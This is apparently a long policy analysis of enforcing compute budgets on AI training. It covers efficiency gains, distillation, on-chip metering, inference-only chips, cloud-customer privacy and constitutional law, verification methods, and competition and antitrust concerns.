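If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of *k* each year, it drops to a tenth after log 10 / log *k* years. A result that took 10^25 FLOP would then take 10^24 after about 2.1 years at *k* = 3, or about 1.3 years at *k* = 6.

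Researchers disagree about *k*. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen. That makes *k* about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about 4 in early 2025. Later that year, Ho and others used scores from many benchmarks and found somewhat faster rates, so a pessimistic regulator could reasonably assume 6.

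The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In late 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported that they could account for less than a hundredfold gain by testing the main innovations of that period on small models and surveying the literature on the rest. Most of the remaining gain that they could explain came from changes that help more as models grow, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, no single *k* applies, because progress has been much slower for small models than for large ones. A limit of 10^24 FLOP may therefore lose effectiveness more slowly than one of 10^27.

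Under a fixed budget of 10^25 FLOP and with *k* = 3, after 2.1 years a developer can build what would have taken 10^26 FLOP when the authority set the limit. The budget still slows the developer, who could otherwise have had another tenfold increase in ability-adjusted compute, but it no longer keeps any particular capability out of reach.

In theory, a budget that falls at the right rate keeps the capability out of reach. Starting from 10^25 FLOP with *k* = 3, the authority would set 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. If the true rate were 6, this schedule would be too slow by a factor of two each year, and after three years developers could do eight times what the authority intended. Each reduction also restricts more companies, most of them harmless, and outlaws some ordinary work that was legal the year before.

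The larger difficulty is that as the limit falls, the sites that matter become harder to detect. A capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today, or 80,000 H100s running for a year, will need only 10,000 H100s after 1.9 years at *k* = 3, or after 1.2 years at *k* = 6. An undeclared site of that size may be too small for a satellite to notice. An authority that starts with a high limit therefore has perhaps one to two years when only large sites matter, and should do its census of chips in that time.

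Distillation from a stronger model makes *k* larger for everyone except the leader, because the developer in second place does not repeat the leader's experiments or pay for its biggest run. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow closely. The difference between the two figures includes the effects of distillation, published research, stolen secrets and efficiency methods that the leaders have already tried.

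A developer that the budget does not cover can distil the models of one that it does, and so needs fewer operations than the limit assumes. But if the budget slows the leading developers, the followers have less to copy, so the budget also slows some developers it does not cover. Regulators can address part of the problem by counting the teacher model's compute towards the student's total, as Casper and colleagues propose, but this works only where they know which model was the teacher.

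Developers can also use less compute for training and more for each answer. A model may produce many attempts and choose the best, or reason longer before it replies. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured. None of the existing compute thresholds that the paper reviews attaches any duty to inference.

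How much compute a smaller training run saves overall depends on how many answers the model then gives. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 10^15 operations, and an answer that compensates for the smaller training run takes a thousand times as many. The 9.9 × 10^25 operations saved in training would be used up after 99 million answers. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, so a company with a mass market gains little. Someone who wants a few thousand very good answers to a dangerous question keeps nearly the whole saving, and would never come near a training limit.

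An authority could respond by including all inference in the budget, which would burden ordinary services as described earlier, or by counting only inference that uses an unusually large amount of compute per answer. It could also try to slow the decline itself. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that restricting algorithmic progress may become necessary, depending on how capable AI is by then. Scher and colleagues would restrict it. Cloud companies could do little to help enforce such restrictions, because a researcher can think of a better algorithm without renting compute.

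### Limits built into the chip

If a chip enforced its own compute allowance, the budget would apply whether a cloud company, a developer or an unknown buyer owned it. Under offline licensing, the chip generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authority. The authority returns a licence for a fixed amount of use, signed with a secret key and tied to that number. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored permanently in its circuits, then counts down the licensed use. The chip needs no internet connection, and a licence cannot be reused.

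*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to build the counter:

- **Many small blocks.** Thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip each check the licence and can each disable an essential function. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. No single failure defeats the design, but the blocks lie exposed all over the chip with no protective casing around them.
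- **One guard processor.** A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure watches everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Engineers can protect one enclosure more easily, but everything depends on it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
- **The counters that chips already have.** This is the cheapest choice and the weakest against a dishonest owner.

The paper favours existing counters for domestic rules with cooperative providers, and the guard processor where the stakes justify it. It rates on-chip metering as a whole "requires R&D", because no working prototype exists. It cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips in use had them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. At *k* = 3, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP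 today would take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP after five and a half years and 1.5 × 10^23 after eight.

Older chips would keep working without a meter. One per cent of today's stock, about 200,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year. The authority would still need the shared ledger to add up the work that different chips did on one model. A state with a good laboratory may also be able to open any enclosure. According to the paper, however, governance hardware need not be impossible to break into, as long as an inspector can see afterwards that somebody did. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats its seals the same way.

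On-chip limits therefore suit a second stage, when cloud companies and auditors already cover most declared compute. They cannot help enforce a budget that starts next year.

### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a different kind of hardware limit. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but lack some operations needed for training. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They envision a pause of about ten years, which the United States and China would both have to want.

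Some of the technology exists. Three members of the group wrote in Mint that companies already make chips with a single model's design and weights built into the circuits. Few people want these chips while a better model arrives every few months, but a pause would remove that drawback. The researchers also propose keeping some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

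Inference-only chips would make a FLOP budget easier to enforce because they would mostly remove the need for providers to determine whether a job is training or inference. Their physical limits would apply equally to cloud customers and to owners outside the cloud. The authority could concentrate its meters and auditors on the remaining chips that can be used for training.

There would be many of those for years. Fithian accepts that someone must find, register and monitor existing chips until they wear out, and that the tools for verifying what they are doing are still in development. He is not very worried, because large training runs are hard to disguise. By his estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, which fits Epoch AI's figures if one excludes chips that Chinese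 companies rent abroad. His argument is sound for runs beyond today's frontier, but much weaker for the limits of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, which far smaller sites can reach, as the table above shows.

Reinforcement learning is another weakness, because most of its chip-hours go into generating text, which inference-only chips do well. A small number of training-capable chips could do the updates while inference-only chips did the rest. Restricting the inference-only chips to approved models would prevent this, because the weights change after every update and nobody would have approved the new ones. Holliday mentions approval as an optional feature of the design, but it would have to be compulsory for a budget meant to cover reinforcement learning.

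According to the three Mint writers, inspectors would also have to watch chip factories closely, and the developers whose models were in use when the pause began could become protected monopolists unless governments regulated them. The writers also expect efficiency gains in training to determine how long a pause could last. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part, though he expects it to change quickly if AI does enough damage.

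## What monitoring reveals about customers

Ledgers, classifiers and auditors all depend on information about customers. Enforcing any budget requires knowing who the customer is and how many chip-hours they use. Each exemption requires more information, which is often what developers most want to keep secret.

### From bank details to model weights

The table ranks what an authority might ask for, from least to most intrusive for a company. But an individual customer might well mind the request in the first row more than the one in the second.

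| Information | What it exposes about people | What it exposes about the business | Does enforcement need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Home addresses, nationalities and identity numbers of directors and owners; login times and places | Investors, suppliers and subsidiaries | Yes, or developers could split their use between accounts |
| Chip-hours | Very little | The size and timing of the next model | Yes |
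| Job type | Very little | How the developer divides its compute between research and customers | Only if the budget treats some work differently |
| Stated purpose | Very little | Product plans | Only for exemptions and for checking the job type |
| Code | Little | Training methods | Only to settle some disputes |
| Training data | Possibly the messages or medical records of millions of people | Private datasets and licensing deals | No, the number of tokens is enough |
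| Model weights | Any personal details that the model has memorised | The finished product, which a thief could run | No, but a fingerprint of the weights would help |

A competitor could estimate the size of a developer's model from its chip-hours. Suppose the competitor learned that the developer in the earlier example had rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the competitor also assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the European Commission's formula would give about 510 billion parameters, compared with the example model's 400 billion. The regulator therefore has good reason to keep each customer's total from other providers.

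A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file. If a developer moved a half-trained model to another provider, matching hashes would show that it was the same model without anyone having to hand over the weights. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a dishonest developer could easily make an old model look new.

### The dispute over the 2024 proposal

Critics of the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers and report their large training runs objected to the first row of the table as well as the later ones. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, warned that the proposal defined a cloud service loosely enough to cover somebody starting a blog or storing family photos.

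The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, said that a driving licence would not be enough for these checks, because foreign visitors can get one and it would not prove that a customer was American. It said providers would probably ask for a passport or green card, and many would keep copies in case they had to prove they had checked. CDT was especially worried about journalists and dissidents. For foreign customers, providers would have had to keep card numbers, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and the time and internet address of every login for two years after the account closed or was last used. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) added that these records would attract hackers and government demands.

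The industry also disputed Commerce's estimate that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey of banks in which a customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. That comparison is unfair to Commerce if most cloud customers are individuals with simple finances, but a large developer with investors in several countries could resemble a bank's more complex customers. The coalition also cited a presidential advisory committee's conclusion that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers.

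Unlike others in the industry, BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, supported checks if they focused on the most capable models. It suggested that the reporting duty begin at a fixed amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, and that customers file the reports themselves. It wanted providers to keep records for at most 90 days.

Supporters of the proposal wanted changes too. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, backed the identity checks and a compute threshold. They wanted to delay the reports on AI training until allied countries adopted similar rules, because foreign developers might otherwise leave American providers to protect their privacy and intellectual property. The Center for AI Policy argued in its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) that the rule was too weak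 because it relied mostly on reviews of providers' written procedures. It proposed requiring each provider to submit a small random sample of real cases every year.

A domestic FLOP budget could avoid much of the trouble over identity. It would apply to Americans and foreigners alike, so providers would not need to know anyone's citizenship. Checks could also begin only when a customer rents a few hundred chips, which would exempt small users such as bloggers. But BSA's 90-day retention period would be too short, because a developer could use half its annual allowance at one provider, close the account and start again elsewhere after the records were deleted. The ledger would have to keep each developer's total for as long as the limit applied, although providers could delete login records and copies of documents much sooner.

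A legal objection proved harder to answer. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless the customer consents or another narrow exception applies. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) pointed out that the Act's definition of such a service closely matches Commerce's definition of a cloud provider. They also argued that the general emergency-powers law from the 1970s on which Commerce partly relied could not override a later, more specific statute. Salgado used to run information security at Google, and Litt was the chief lawyer for the US intelligence community, so the objection did not come only from privacy campaigners. BSA and CDT raised it too.

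Since a domestic budget would need an act of Congress, Congress could write an exception for compute records into the same law. The wider 1986 statute that contains the Act is already under pressure for revision. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) describes parts of it as decades out of date. A ledger run by a private body might avoid the Act, which restricts disclosure of customer records to governments but not to other companies. If the private body just passed the records on to the regulator, though, a court could treat the arrangement as disclosure to the government.

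### What encryption hides from the provider

Cloud companies have spent years making it harder for themselves to read their customers' data. They encrypt it in storage and as it travels over networks, and customers can keep the keys. Ordinary encryption has a gap, because a chip normally has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. Confidential computing closes the gap in four steps:

1. The chip sets aside a protected area that the provider's own software and staff cannot read.
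2. It produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of what hardware and software are running there.
3. The customer checks the signature and releases the decryption key to the protected area.
4. The job runs inside, and the results leave in encrypted form.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell versions of this. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a Note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, reports that Amazon's maintenance staff can use only a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Microsoft promises not to build backdoors or give any government its encryption keys.

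A cloud provider can enforce most of a FLOP budget even when it cannot read what is on the machine. It knows who rented the chips and for how long because it assigned them, and it can cut off the customer's access. It can also measure the chips' power draw and network traffic, which a classifier can use as evidence of the type of workload.

Converting hours into operations becomes harder because the provider cannot see the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 also turns off its internal performance counters in confidential mode, since they could leak information about the job. The provider must trust the customer's figure for utilisation or assume the chip ran at full speed. It also cannot check whether the customer was really doing exempt safety testing or, as Heim and colleagues noted, which data the customer trained on.

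A regulator that wanted those details immediately would have to make the provider break its own protections. Lu's article is about whether the US Constitution would allow that.

### When a provider acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, not by private companies, but a company becomes the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the government. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. American law requires internet companies to report these images when they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files, because no law required it to do so.

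On that reasoning, Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would not have made cloud companies into agents, because it would have required them to report only training they knew about. A law that required them to inspect training data probably would make them agents, since there is no public sign that they inspect it for their own reasons.

A FLOP budget would require providers to count and perhaps classify their customers' work, so it is more exposed to legal challenge than the 2024 proposal. A government lawyer could reply that providers have their own business reasons for monitoring, since they already log chip-hours for billing and ban harmful uses in their terms. That reply is convincing for counting but much weaker for a classifier that the law requires and whose alarm threshold the regulator chooses.

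Courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. Two federal appeals courts found that officials who opened such files had gone beyond the company's own search, while two others allowed officials to open them. The same disagreement could arise if an official demanded a customer's code after a classifier raised an alarm.

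### When customers can expect privacy

Even for a government agent, the Fourth Amendment applies only to a "search", which means intruding where a person expects privacy and courts consider that expectation reasonable. Lu compares encrypting data to locking a briefcase. The Supreme Court has also become more protective of digital records. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it protected records of where a phone had been. People create location records just by carrying a phone, whereas a customer who turns on confidential computing has chosen to keep its data private.

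Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a right to privacy. He compared encrypted text to a letter in a foreign language, which the police may translate if they obtained it lawfully. Lu answers that almost anyone can learn a language but nobody can guess a good key, and that Kerr was writing before the phone cases. Lu's answer is persuasive, but no court has settled the question for data in the cloud.

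A better reply for a regulator is that businesses in regulated industries have to accept some inspection. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker first. These cases suggest that a budget law could require routine reports of compute use but should let a provider or customer contest any further demand before complying.

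### Records that customers have already shared

Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The leading case, *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), concerned the numbers a person dialled, which the telephone company recorded for its own business. Lu reasons that purchases of compute and logs of its use are similar to those numbers, so the government could collect them without a warrant. Data the customer stores or processes in encrypted form would remain protected, like the conversation on a telephone line. The Stored Communications Act would still restrict access to the logs, but Congress can change a statute far more easily than the Constitution.

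The distinction between records and contents becomes less clear as measurements become more detailed. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a city searched people's homes by reading their electricity meters every 15 minutes, because the readings showed what was happening inside, but that the search was reasonable. The classifiers described earlier use readings of a chip's power taken at least once a second. Courts protect homes more than data centres, so the case might not help a developer much, but collecting a monthly total of chip-hours is legally safer than recording power continuously.

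Providers might also ask customers to consent to monitoring. Lu finds courts divided on whether customers give up their privacy by accepting a company's terms of service, and notes that the three big providers' terms never state that the companies will monitor content for law enforcement. A budget law could make them add a clear clause on monitoring. But if every provider had to include it, customers would have little real choice about consenting.

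### Forced decryption as forced speech

The First Amendment protects people from having to speak as well as from censorship, but courts allow the government to require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the burden is reasonable. Lu expects reports of compute use to pass this test. A report on whether a model could help with cyberattacks might fail, since the provider would be giving an uncertain opinion.

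Forcing a provider to write decryption software also raises a free speech problem, because American courts have treated some computer code as speech, including encryption code published by academics. Lu argues that a cloud company's encryption also expresses its public position on privacy, so a compulsory backdoor would make the company contradict its own promises. The government would then need to show that the backdoor was narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Lu thinks the government would fail, because a backdoor would expose every customer to catch a few, and those few could add their own encryption.

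In the nearest test case, the FBI obtained an order in 2016 for Apple to write software that would bypass the security of an iPhone used in a mass shooting in San Bernardino. Apple objected, and the FBI found another way into the phone before a court could fully resolve the dispute.

One counterargument is that decryption software is a tool that nobody would read as Apple's or Amazon's opinion. Since 1994, federal law has required American telephone companies to design networks that the police can wiretap with a warrant or other legal authority. Lu replies that code can be both useful and expressive, but courts have not decided how much protection code gets when a company writes it only because the law requires it. A legislature could avoid the question by forbidding providers to rent out very large clusters in confidential mode. That would not force anyone to write code, but it would make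 model weights easier to steal.

Lu would therefore let governments collect objective measures, such as the compute used and the length of a run, but not demand opinions about a model or access to encrypted content. Lu concedes that regulators who receive less information may find compute rules less useful. The missing information matters less for a FLOP budget than for the 2024 proposal, because the budget limits compute, which providers can measure. It becomes a problem again with each exemption that depends on what the customer was doing.

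### The position in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about living people, not companies. It therefore covers the names and addresses of a corporation's directors, but mostly not the number of chip-hours the corporation uses. A provider needs a legal ground to process such personal details, and a duty under EU or member state law would be one. A duty under American law would not, so a provider serving European customers could be required by the US to process details that the GDPR forbids it to process.

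Even with a legal ground, the provider may collect only the data it needs and keep it only as long as necessary. CDT considered the two-year retention rule in the 2024 proposal inconsistent with this principle. In 2022, the EU's highest court struck down an EU rule that opened registers of beneficial owners to the general public. A European compute ledger should therefore be open only to the regulator and the relevant providers.

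Training data would be harder to inspect. When a developer stores personal data with a cloud company, the company normally has to follow the developer's instructions and may not examine the data for its own purposes. A European FLOP budget law could authorise inspections, but lawmakers would have to show that they were necessary and proportionate, which would be difficult if counting tokens served the same purpose.

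### Proving compliance without showing the data

Several methods could give a regulator the answers it needs without revealing the underlying data. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) proposes that software in the chip collect only a few facts, such as whether a run has passed a compute threshold. It would also allow the software to take snapshots of the weights, but this could disclose much more, since a snapshot from late in training is nearly the finished model. It would be safer if the developer kept the snapshots and registered only their hashes.

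**Attested metering.** A small program inside the protected area could count operations and send the provider a signed total without revealing the customer's code or data. The provider would check the signature to confirm that the customer had not altered the program. Attestation is already sold commercially, but it shows what software is running, not how many operations it has performed. The main missing part is a trustworthy counter, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed as still needing research.

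Signatures are also only as reliable as the hardware that produces them. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud customer does not have, so attested metering would suit rented chips better than chips a developer owns.

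**Proofs about training.** A developer could save snapshots of its weights at intervals during a run and register their hashes. An inspector would later choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training between two snapshots and check that the result matched. The inspector would see code, data and weights, but only for the chosen intervals and possibly on the developer's premises. Chips often produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the inspector has to allow for small differences without making it too easy to cheat. The method also checks only the runs that the developer declares, so the inspector would still need chip-hour records to find out whether there were others.

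Cryptography can in principle make the inspector unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system that produces such proofs for neural network training. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The example model has 40,000 times as many parameters and would need many thousands of steps, so this method is far from practical for frontier models.

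A neutral outside auditor could read the code and logs in a secure room and tell the regulator only how many operations counted towards the budget. This requires no new technology, and financial auditors already handle confidential records in a similar way, but there must be enough people who understand large training runs and do not work for a competitor. Bernabei and colleagues also ask who would trust these verifiers and how they would keep the information safe. A leak from an auditor who had visited several laboratories could be worse than a leak from any single laboratory.

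A legally mandated auditor might count as a government agent in Lu's sense, so the law should let a developer challenge an inspection before it begins. Auditors could handle only the cases that chip-hours cannot settle, such as a claimed exemption or a disputed utilisation figure. A developer that wanted to keep its code private could then accept a count from the provider that assumes full utilisation, and lose some of its allowance as a result.

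## Effects on competition

A provider that enforces a FLOP budget learns when its customers are about to train a new model, and it can cut them off. Some of those customers are also its competitors. Whether a budget would strengthen the largest companies or hold them back depends on who divides the compute, how they divide it and how much choice customers have.

### Who rents out the machines

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61 per cent of the world's $167.7 billion spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites Synergy Research Group's estimates of 26 per cent for Amazon Web Services (AWS), 19 for Microsoft and 16 for Google. AWS had lost three percentage points in a year and Microsoft one, while Google had gained three, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième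 trimestre* (2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4 per cent each, and SpaceX, which only began selling cloud services in 2026, had 3.

Providers' shares of the market for rented AI chips are harder to establish. Synergy estimates that AI services make up about a third of the cloud market, or some $56 billion a quarter, but its figures include software platforms as well as machines. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, specialise in renting out AI chips. They had 5 per cent of the whole cloud market in early 2026 and, according to Synergy's chief analyst, "a substantially larger share" of its AI segments (Computer Weekly, *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating*, 2026). The market for rented chips may therefore be less concentrated than the cloud market as a whole, although five companies own most of the chips.

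The cloud market is much more concentrated in some countries than it is worldwide. In the UK, AWS and Microsoft have about 40 per cent each and Google has 10 per cent, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* (2026). Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares, which gives roughly 1,350 for the world and at least 3,300 for the UK. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

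### What competition authorities have found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. Its inquiry group found that AWS and Microsoft had entrenched market power and that customers very rarely switched providers (Mondaq, *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*, 2026). Providers' services work differently, so customers who move must rebuild their software, and providers also charged "egress fees" for taking data out. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) also lists the high cost of building data centres and the cost of retraining staff who know only one provider's system as barriers.

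The group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on their conduct. In March 2026 the CMA's board accepted voluntary commitments instead. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by the CMA's first progress check in October, both companies had connected their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's, and dropped fees for customers who move their data to another provider. The CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between providers. It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation.

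The CMA has separately proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, partly because of how Microsoft licenses that software to rival cloud providers. The CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue, rights to be consulted and, in some cases, a degree of exclusivity or control. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, limit other companies' access to compute and give the cloud companies sensitive information about AI models. They did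 not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The European Commission opened three cloud investigations in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places special duties on the largest digital platforms. Two concern whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure should have those duties in cloud computing, and the third concerns whether the Act suits the cloud. The Commission aimed to finish the first two in about a year and the third in 18 months. Another EU law, the Data Act, is due to ban charges for switching cloud provider from January 2027.

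### Providers that judge their rivals

Cloud companies often compete with AI developers they supply, and own stakes in others. *The "Safety" Cartel*, an AI Central newsletter article, reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and receives a share of its revenue until 2030, and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. A provider with such a stake profits if its partner finishes a model before an independent rival does.

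A cloud provider could help its partner without openly breaking a rule. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s, it would give its partner almost three more months on the chips if it accepted the partner's figure of 40 per cent utilisation but assumed full utilisation for a rival. It could also answer the partner's appeal in a day and the rival's in a month.

This is a prediction, since no cloud company has yet had to enforce a FLOP budget, but there is some evidence of the motive. Kirkwood reports that the CMA found Microsoft charged more for its software when customers got it through AWS or Google Cloud than through Azure.

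### Incumbents and past use

A budget based on past use would shut out newcomers, which does more harm when the market is changing quickly. SpaceX went from having no cloud business to being one of the world's top ten cloud providers within a year. Cloud revenue is not the same as training compute, but an authority that set budgets using the previous year's figures for either would have missed a significant competitor.

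US FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said in September 2026 that AI companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. Both Gomez and the companies asking for the exemption have a commercial interest in the matter.

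### Compliance costs for small providers

Much of the cost of enforcing a budget is fixed. A provider needs metering software, staff to check identities and a secure connection to the shared ledger whether it has ten large customers or a thousand. If these cost $5 million a year, AWS, whose revenue is running at $184 billion a year, would spend about 0.003 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a provider with annual revenue of $100 million would spend 5 per cent.

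Those costs are invented, but the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, offers a real precedent. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that supply websites with advertising, analytics and similar tools. In the week after the GDPR took effect in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated because websites were more likely to drop small ones. The number of suppliers recovered by the end of the year. Websites may have been avoiding legal risk rather than cost, and AI developers might likewise avoid a small provider if they feared that its mistakes would get them suspended.

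Heim and colleagues expected oversight of compute providers to have a limited effect on competition, because it would cover only providers able to support large-scale AI and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That scope would exclude ordinary web hosts but include neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which are much smaller than AWS but rent out large enough clusters. Even without a FLOP budget, Synergy's chief analyst expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge or disappear.

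### Losing the threat of switching

Customers get better terms when their supplier knows they can leave. Most of the businesses the CMA studied had little of this bargaining power. The largest AI developers have more, because they rent from several providers at once and buy enough to negotiate.

If a developer holds its own allowance and can use it with any provider, a shared ledger need not stop it from switching providers for a lower price or better service. If the authority instead gave each provider a quota to hand out, or assigned each developer to a particular cluster, providers could raise prices with little risk of losing customers. A single public body that leased out all the machines would have even more power.

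A cap could also improve customers' bargaining position. If providers had more chips than the permitted training required, they would compete for a fixed amount of work and might cut prices. However, if demand for inference, such as running chatbots, were high enough to occupy the spare chips, providers would have no reason to discount training.

### How a cap could help smaller developers

A limit that is the same for everyone restrains the largest developers first. Suppose the leader can afford a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a smaller rival can afford 5 × 10^25. A cap of 10^26 FLOP per model would reduce the leader's advantage from ten times to two, without limiting the rival. Cutting both companies' use by the same percentage would leave the leader with ten times as much compute as the rival.

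In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, which proposes the AI Allowances described earlier, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue that the high cost of compute has turned frontier AI into an oligopoly. They estimate that answering ChatGPT's roughly 2.5 billion daily prompts takes around 10^27 FLOP a year, which few newcomers could afford. They expect permits to help academics and small companies, who could profit by being efficient. They point to DeepSeek, which developed cheaper methods while US export rules restricted its access to the best chips.

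DeepSeek provides some evidence that companies can compete with less compute, but little evidence about whether permits would help universities. Bornstein and Bedi would give more free permits to organisations with higher existing use, so a university that runs few models would receive few to sell.

A hard cap also leaves existing models in service. If a government imposes a limit of 10^25 FLOP after the leaders have trained models with 10^26, no newcomer can lawfully repeat that training. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a newcomer would need about two years to match those models within the limit. During that time, the leaders could sell models that no newcomer could lawfully match.

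A neutral allocator could help newcomers more than a cap alone by guaranteeing computing time to start-ups and researchers, as EuroHPC and NAIRR do on a small scale. It is unknown whether it would still set aside as much time for them when the leading companies wanted the same chips.

### When companies agree limits themselves

Developers might try to limit compute without waiting for a law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI companies in democratic countries could coordinate on safety standards and development limits, including on training compute. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. The law firm Holland & Knight analysed the problem later that year.

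The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and "naked" restrictions on output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Holland & Knight explains that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If the court classified it as a naked restriction, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. A court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

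A promise by five rivals to train no model with more than 10^26 FLOP would carry a high antitrust risk. The companies could argue that compute is an input and that they would still compete on price, quality and efficiency, but the Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to similar arguments. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned competitive bidding by its members on the grounds that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

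Most antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but thought official guidance would help. One warned of industries that had used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that agencies lack the expertise to weigh lost competition against public safety, and that if they tried, it would invite other industries to offer their own social justifications. A third thought the government should regulate frontier AI directly.

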